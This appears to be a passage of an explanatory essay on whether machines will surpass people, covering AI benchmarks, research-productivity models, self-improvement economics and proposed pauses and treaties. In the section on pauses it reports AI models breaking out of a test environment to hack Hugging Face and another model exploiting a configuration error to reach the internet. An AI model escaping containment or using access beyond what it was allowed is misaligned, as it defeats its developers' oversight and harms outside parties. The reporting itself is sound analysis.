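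Mathematicians already knew the answers to these problems, so solving open problems is a harder test. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had produced new results on ten major open questions, including a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, a central question in group theory. The company said that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. Astra also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi cautions that a valid Lean proof may prove a different theorem from the one announced, though the results looked good so far.

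OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but the announcement gave no overall success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, they chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

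Astra solved 3% of the problems, none of which any human mathematician had solved. They were also the problems left over after people had used AI to solve some of the easier ones. The two solutions cost at most about $10,000 each, far less than a mathematician's annual salary, even if Astra spent its whole budget on every problem. Machines have therefore surpassed people at some research mathematics in peak performance and cost, but the system is unreliable, failing on 97% of the problems. People also still did part of a mathematician's work, because Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty.

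### Science, puzzles and office work

Leading models also score higher than experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Answering exam questions is only a small part of a scientist's job, which also includes deciding what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a test of this skill in which Favaro and Clark compared the decisions of AI systems with those of human AI researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

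That lead is modest, and making a good decision at one point in a project doesn't show that a machine could complete the whole project. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is sceptical of a more dramatic figure, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves. People are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle is a small game-like world whose rules the player must discover by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve all of them, while the best AI model scored less than 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions.

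The lower score comes from a standard harness used for every company's models, so it is the right one for comparing models. The higher score, 99.9%, comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers discount it for this reason. But a model with a better harness is still a machine, so the higher score is a fair measure of whether machines that engineers can now build match people, as long as the harness doesn't contain human solutions to the puzzles.

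Astra also took about half as many actions per level as human players. But ARC Prize said that Astra's result did not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles, unlike offices, are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

OSWorld 2.0 comes closer to office work, since it tests models on tasks they carry out on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. Astra still fails more than one task in four. An employer would be unlikely to accept that failure rate from a clerk unless the clerk's pay was very low and someone else checked the work.

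### Half the time, or four times in five

The organisation METR measures the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a system can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. The tasks mostly involve software. In METR's table of January 2026, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

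In May 2026, METR estimated that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview fails half the time is 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need plenty of tasks around that length to measure it, and if a model passes most of the longest ones, they can only guess how long a task would have to be for it to fail half the time. The 16 hours is therefore a minimum, and nobody can use it to tell whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

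A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that the machine can replace someone for two working days, because it would fail at half of such tasks. The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR put it at about a quarter of an hour, or roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. That ratio is what we would expect if the odds of success fell in proportion to the length of the task:

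odds of success = *H*/*t*,

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task. If *H* is 60 minutes, a 15-minute task has odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. If the same rule held for a model with a 16-hour horizon, it would reach 80% on tasks of four hours, but 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, since a test with a limited number of tasks can't measure 99% reliability well. But it shows why the same machine can look superhuman to a mathematician, who needs one correct proof, and useless to someone who runs a payroll.

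Unreliability matters less when answers are easy to check. A system that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a program such as Lean can identify the correct answer. Real attempts are not fully independent, however, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems altogether. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved in each run, the expected total would have been about eleven.

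Time horizons are better evidence for the argument than the long history of carts and steam engines, because they measure what machines do without a person directing them. They have grown fast enough to rule out the idea that machines only amplify human work. But the record covers only a few years, and only tasks that testers can mark. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that AI has passed human experts on tasks that are bounded, well-defined and measurable. Machines might do equally well on vaguer work, such as settling a quarrel between colleagues, but these tests can't show whether they do.

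Progress is uneven even among measurable tasks. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### Physical work

None of these tests requires a machine to move anything. Factory robots weld faster and more consistently than people, but engineers design the factory around the robots so that each part arrives in the same place every time. An electrician wiring a house has to work in a building that nobody designed to be easy to wire, and feel for cables they can't see.

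The researchers in the 2023 survey didn't see physical work as uniquely hard for machines. They gave machines at least an even chance of folding laundry within ten years, and five of the six tasks they expected to take longer than that involved no physical work. Mathematics turned out to be easier than they expected, so their forecast for wiring could also be wrong, in either direction. We can't infer the direction from machines' success at proving theorems, because a theorem-proving program can practise millions of times on a computer, while a robot electrician has to practise on physical walls.

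### When forecasters expect machines to match people

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that it has become hard to find a task that AI researchers confidently expect to stay beyond machines for long. Some say openly that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as they did before. This is an impression from conversations, and forecasts that give dates vary much more than those conversations suggest.

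The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when AI would meet a demanding standard, outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 50% chance of it happening by 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predictions) by 2047. Those dates assume that it happens this century, so someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at only 40% (80% × 50%).

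*My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, uses a lower bar, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives a 25% chance of reaching that by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, mainly because of the growth of METR's time horizons. It says the forecast could be wrong if improvement gets harder at the top of the human range, where AI has less human work to learn from. It also predicts a delay before employers use such AI for half of those jobs, with a 50% chance that the delay lasts more than ten years.

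*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes an earlier and narrower forecast from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. Such a system would match or surpass AI researchers, but that leaves open how soon it would match nurses and plumbers. Clark's company sells AI, which is a reason for caution about his optimism, though his position gives him access to results that outsiders don't have.

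Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already exists, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. But 52% thought that it would take a fundamental discovery, and past trends can't predict when that will happen. Only 6% thought that a system considerably better than the best experts already exists.

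## Could progress level off on its own?

Technological progress could level off without any disaster or ban, but most of the limits that researchers have identified would slow it rather than stop it. A *plateau* is a lasting levelling-off of technological capability without a collapse. It would refute the claim that machines will some day surpass humans only if it were permanent and began before machines had surpassed us. The most likely cause of such a plateau is a decline in the number of researchers before machines can do research without people.

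### Why a plateau near today's level is unlikely

Bostrom finds it implausible that technology will stay near its present level, because people would then have just reached its final state at a time when it was changing exceptionally fast. He also calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer in 2100 than in 2007. Neither point rules out a plateau, since an S-shaped curve is steepest halfway up and rapid change therefore doesn't prove that the limit is far away. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, while anyone who predicts a plateau expects it to end.

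His better argument is that if a technology requires a long series of feasible steps, the length of the series only affects how long the work takes. Scientists can already describe technologies they can't yet build, such as treatments that control ageing. He asks people who doubt that these will ever arrive whether they mean never, or only not within 50 or 200 years.

Difficulty could therefore cause a permanent plateau only if engineers couldn't break the work into feasible steps. For that to happen, according to Bostrom, every route forward would have to depend on enormously complex systems that can't tolerate errors and that engineers couldn't build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Safety measures might not help, because they make a system more complex. For example, hiring more guards for a site increases the risk that one of them is working for the attackers.

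Bostrom thinks it unlikely that such barriers would block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. That reply is weaker here, because a barrier to AI alone would keep machines below the human level. But AI is unlikely to face this kind of difficulty. Engineers can't easily test the parts of a neural network separately, but they train the whole network by trial and error, adjusting it slightly after each batch of examples. The network also usually still works after losing some of its connections.

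### Research is getting harder

A more common worry is that progress will fade because each discovery takes more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. Effort was rising substantially, while results per researcher were falling sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

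In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives examples from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but crop yield growth slowed by 15%.

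Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an earlier draft of the chip study objects to the word "harder". Chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. The draft estimated that the number of researchers grew 25-fold, so each researcher now adds over a million times as much density per doubling as one did then. Research productivity has fallen only if we measure progress in percentages. For AI, percentages are probably the right measure, because steady gains in what machines can do usually require repeated doublings of computing power.

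### Three futures for research

Economists describe this pattern with an equation for how fast technology improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *S* · *A*^(1−β).

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers (in units that avoid an extra constant), and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is *S*/*A*^β. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers must therefore rise β times as fast as technology. Chip density grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew by about 7%, which makes β about 0.2 for chips. Estimates for the whole economy are around 3. By this measure, chip research has become harder unusually slowly, even though chips are the standard example of falling research productivity.

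The equation has a convenient solution. *A*^β rises in direct proportion to the total research that people have done, counted in researcher-years. What happens to technology depends on how that total grows:

- If *S* grows exponentially at a rate *n*, the total does too, and technology ends up growing exponentially at the rate *n*/β.
- If *S* is constant, the total rises in proportion to time, so *A* eventually rises as *t*^(1/β). Growth keeps slowing, but technology has no ceiling.
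- If *S* shrinks towards zero at a steady rate, the total approaches a limit, and so does technology.

In the last case, if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years' work by today's researchers. The table shows the level of technology in each case, starting from 1, with β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year.

| Number of researchers | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | Ceiling |
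|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 | none |
| Constant | 1.59 | 2.52 | 3.14 | none |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of technology takes eight times as long as the one before. The first takes 233 years and the second almost 1,900. If machines still had far to go, this slowdown would rule out a forecast that they will surpass humans within decades, but not the claim that they will eventually do so. Technology levels off completely only if the number of researchers shrinks.

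The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, explored that possibility because populations may shrink. He used a slightly more general version of the equation and assumed that everyone has some chance of coming up with ideas. If initial growth is *g* and the population falls at a rate η, the ceiling in the simple version is

*A** = *A*₀(1 + β*g*/η)^(1/β).

He found that if both rates were 1%, income per person would level off at about 60 to 90% above its present level, depending on the estimate of β. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

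A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy. Births have fallen further since. In 2024, the UN estimated the rate at about 1.0 in China and about 2.2 worldwide, and projected that the world's population would peak in the 2080s.

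Several things could postpone the ceiling. Only a small share of people do research, and a tenfold rise in that share would make up for 230 years of population decline at 1% a year. Fertility could also recover. Jones mentions the suggestion that groups with large families may come to make up more of the population. One such group is Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. But the share of people who do research can't rise forever, so a population that never stopped shrinking would eventually bring progress to an end. Of the limits in this section, population decline is the clearest example of one that could stop progress as well as delay it.

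### Diminishing returns in AI

Thorstad argues specifically against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond. People catch the easy fish first, and the remaining ones live deeper and are harder to fool. He argues that machines that took over the fishing would have the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the pond, not in who is fishing.

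He adds that one slow component can hold back a whole process. Even if engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time, the program would run only ten times faster. Some components may also have little room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level code that already achieves 50% of its possible efficiency, so engineers can at most double its efficiency.

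Thorstad also doubts that better hardware makes machines proportionately more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly.

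These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but machines could surpass people without one. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His survey raises a more serious worry that if steady gains require exponential growth in computing power, they will slow when that growth does.

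### Energy, money and data

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Computing power depends on physical resources, so it cannot keep growing that fast for long.

One limit is energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Today's AI chips use very roughly 10^−12 joules per arithmetic operation, over 300 million times as much, though the true gap is smaller because one operation erases many bits. Ordinary transistors will also stop improving well before reaching Landauer's limit. Thorstad notes that transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that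 packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat.

Even if engineers made chips a million times more efficient, training compute would use up the whole gain in about nine years if it kept growing 4.5-fold a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the electricity supply. But this limit can't keep machines below the human level forever. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow human intelligence on very little energy.

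Money imposes a similar limit. If spending on AI started at half a percent of the world's output and doubled every year, it would exceed everything the world produces within eight years. Long before then, growth in spending would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. These constraints would delay progress, but people could keep adding to the stock of chips each year, as they have with roads and railways.

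*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses estimates from Epoch AI that suggest how much a slowdown in computing growth would matter. Engineers can improve a model by using more computing power or by finding more efficient algorithms. Computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called *effective compute*, and each 2.7-fold increase in it raises a model's score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities by about 6.5 points. If training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the score rises by about 17 points a year. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the score would still rise by about 7 points a year. This second estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and their progress has historically depended on growing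 computing power.

AI research has slowed before. Governments cut funding in the mid-1970s, after early programs did less than promised, and investors lost interest again in the late 1980s, when the market for "expert systems" (programs that applied rules taken from human experts) collapsed. Both "AI winters" ended, partly because chips kept improving, paid for mostly by buyers with no interest in AI. Another winter might last longer, because AI companies now pay for much of the newest hardware, and a fall in their spending could slow progress in chips too.

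A shortage of good data could be harder to overcome. Machines can practise mathematics and programming without human examples because a computer can check their answers, but no computer can reliably check whether someone has comforted a grieving friend well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore considers an uneven future in which AI improves quickly at "narrow" skills, such as improving algorithms, while its "broad" skills stall for lack of data. If that lasted, machines would surpass humans at many things but not at everything. But it need not last, since children learn to talk and to get on with others from far less language than an AI model reads in training.

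### When machines join the researchers

The equation so far counts only human researchers, but machines can add to *S*. Suppose their help makes the total research effort proportional to *A*^*k*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*k*−β). If *k* is larger than β, machines increase the research effort faster than research gets harder, so progress accelerates even with a constant number of people. If *k* is smaller than β, growth still slows, though less than it would without machines.

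*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure which side of that line AI research is on. It estimates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The reasoning runs in a loop:

1. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the score of the next model by 0.065 points.
2. If each point is worth 15%, this makes research about 1% more productive.
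3. Research that is 1% more productive eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, and the loop starts again.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, an initial gain of 1% would lead to another 0.6%, then 0.35% and so on, and the loop would fade out after a total gain of about 2.4%. But the 9% appears to be rising, so the paper doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

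This result depends heavily on the assumption in step 3 that algorithms and research effort have both tripled every year. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and AI has already passed it. With the lowest estimate the paper cites, 1.5-fold a year for small models, the threshold would be over 40%.

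*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same contest with a "reproduction number" similar to the one epidemiologists use. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and the gains compound. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether machines are driving it.

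Reports from inside the industry are mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". It also judged the model far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers.

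Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with these findings. One outside tester, METR (2026), examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up the company's research. METR was not paid, but it had only ten working days of access for tests on five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. AI could also be making research 50% faster without doubling its speed.

Researchers could produce eight times as much code but work less than twice as fast if writing code isn't what holds them back. If coding took up half of a project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish only twice as fast. The rest of the time may be spent waiting for experiments. By one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

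Technology has no ceiling while the number of human researchers is constant or growing, even without help from machines. If that number shrinks towards zero, machines could prevent a plateau without setting off an explosion, but they would have to be able to do research by themselves, so that people could replace missing researchers by building more machines. Helping the remaining researchers wouldn't be enough. If machines made each of them twice as productive, the research still to come would rise from 100 years' worth to 200, but the ceiling in the table would rise only from 1.59 to 1.91.

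The reply that machines could take over the research assumes much of what the long-trend argument is supposed to prove, since a machine that can do research unaided has already matched people at one of the hardest things they do. The reply also works only if such machines arrive before the shortage of researchers becomes severe. The UN projects that the world's population won't begin to shrink until the 2080s, and the number of researchers could keep growing long after that.

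## Could people decide to stop it?

People could decide to stop building more capable machines, but this would end the rise in their abilities only if everyone able to continue the work stopped and nobody ever started again. The pauses AI companies have announced so far lasted weeks, and most proposals for laws or treaties would slow or postpone the work. A ban on AI would be enough to keep machines from surpassing humans at everything, even if every other technology kept improving.

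Muehlhauser and Salamon report that Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter both thought the most likely obstacle was disinclination, meaning that people might not want to build machines that surpass humans. Active prevention, unlike disinclination, would need enforcement, and Chalmers doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. He once discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build the technology first.

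### What a lasting halt requires

A lasting halt has to cover everyone who could continue the work, give them a way to check on one another, and have no end date.

If the leader stops and a rival is two years behind, the frontier stands still for about two years and then advances again. The pause may last somewhat longer, because the rival no longer has anyone to copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long such partial halts would last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

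Checks matter because a government that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat too, even if it would prefer that everyone stopped.

A pause with an end date delays progress by its own length at most. The delay may be shorter, because chip factories can keep running during the pause and researchers then return to better hardware. Even an agreement with no end date can fail when a later government withdraws from it. If the risk of such a failure is 1% a year, the agreement has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%. That risk might fall over time, however, as people got used to living without such machines and the skills needed to build them died out.

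### Technologies that people refused

People have refused useful technologies before, with very different degrees of success:

| Technology | Who refused it | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Japan, partly | About 200 years | Hunting with guns in Japan, better guns abroad |
| Nuclear power | Italy, Germany and others | Italy since 1987, Germany since 2011 | Reactors in many other countries |
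| Human reproductive cloning | Nearly everyone | About 30 years | Cloning of animals, including monkeys |
| CFCs | Every country | Since the late 1980s | Refrigeration with other chemicals |

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making large numbers of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin wrote that the country then went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Critics object that Japan never really gave up guns. Farmers still shot at animals, lords kept guns in their armouries, and smiths went on making them under licence. These critics say the long peace removed the demand for better guns, so nobody had to renounce them. Neither account supports the idea of a lasting halt, because gunmakers in Europe and America carried on. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers hurried to buy and copy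 modern weapons.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* traces resistance to nuclear power back to 1964, when opponents defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors. AI Impacts estimates that countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by refusing nuclear power. These refusals hardly affected the state of the art, since engineers elsewhere kept building reactors. They may not last even in the countries that made them, since Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to bring nuclear power back.

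Human reproductive cloning is the closest example of the whole world refusing a technology without inspectors to enforce the refusal. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is no credible evidence of a cloned child, although no binding global treaty forbids cloning people. The main reason is probably that few people have wanted to try. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few parents would accept such odds, and a country that clones people gains no advantage over its rivals. But the technique has improved. Chinese researchers announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018, so anyone who wanted to clone a person now would start much closer to success.

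The ban on CFCs, chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans, meets all the conditions for a lasting halt. CFCs damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has no end date. Scientists can check compliance by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. But nobody had to give up refrigerators, because manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs. Machines that surpass humans could have no permitted substitute, since any machine that did the same work as well would also break the ban.

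A technology's value doesn't guarantee that people will pursue it, though Harris thinks intelligence is too valuable for anyone to forgo. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The most valuable is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which AI Impacts estimates could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments that would have to come first. This is a counterexample to Harris but a weak precedent for AI, because a cooler planet benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, while AI companies can charge their customers.

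### Letters and pauses in AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and to cover all the main developers. No leading laboratory announced that it would comply. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year.

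In October 2025, a larger group called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted by Scher and colleagues). The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 was milder. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown.

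The pauses that followed were responses to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned runs for longer, while smaller ones continued. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though the company disclosed this only on 23 October. OpenAI had used the pause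 to find and close the gaps through which its models could escape, which prepared it to continue training.

Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That condition makes sense for a company that fears being overtaken, but it rules out a pause in a close race, when one might be most useful.

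Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless came to favour a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, and added that progress would "still seem fast". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, which Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under these principles, regulators could block training or deployment when capabilities passed a threshold without matching gains in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decided so, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Waiting 90 days for each of ten generations of models would add at most two and a half years.

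Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He presented such measures as experiments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every three months, a six-week delay would equal half a doubling.

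Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about the time needed. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

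OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Machines would already have surpassed humans by the time they reached such a limit, so it wouldn't affect the argument from the long trend. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, but Congress can't bind laboratories in China, and a later Congress could repeal the law. President Donald Trump is unlikely to help. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had ruled out holding the technology back (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

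### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, have drafted an agreement meant to cover the whole world. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

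- Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Training with fewer than 10^22 would need neither.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit is below what companies have already used. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 16 hidden chips would need about two years to reach the limit, while 5,000 would need just over two days.

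These rules would soon fail if research continued. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take only 16 in a little over six years. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

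Inspectors could check chips more easily than ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how they could locate computing hardware, confirm that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and check that the results of model tests are genuine, even when a powerful state is trying to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, but leaves open which research to forbid. That is hard to decide because an algorithm that improves a permitted system, such as a self-driving car, may also improve a forbidden one.

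The most obvious objection to the treaty is that the governments it needs don't want it. Scher and colleagues concede this, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who understand it. That may be a good reason to sign, but it doesn't make signing likely, especially while leaders disagree about the size of the risk. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

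The draft also leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A country that left the treaty could therefore begin a forbidden training run quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in order to propose a treaty that governments might sign.

Another objection is that officials with the power to track chips and question researchers could abuse it. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. Their answer holds only if somebody will soon build a superintelligence that people can control.

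Even if the treaty worked perfectly, it would only delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until researchers can show, through years of success, that they know how to make AI systems do what people intend. They think this could take decades, but they hope people will one day be able to build superintelligence safely.

### A world dictatorship

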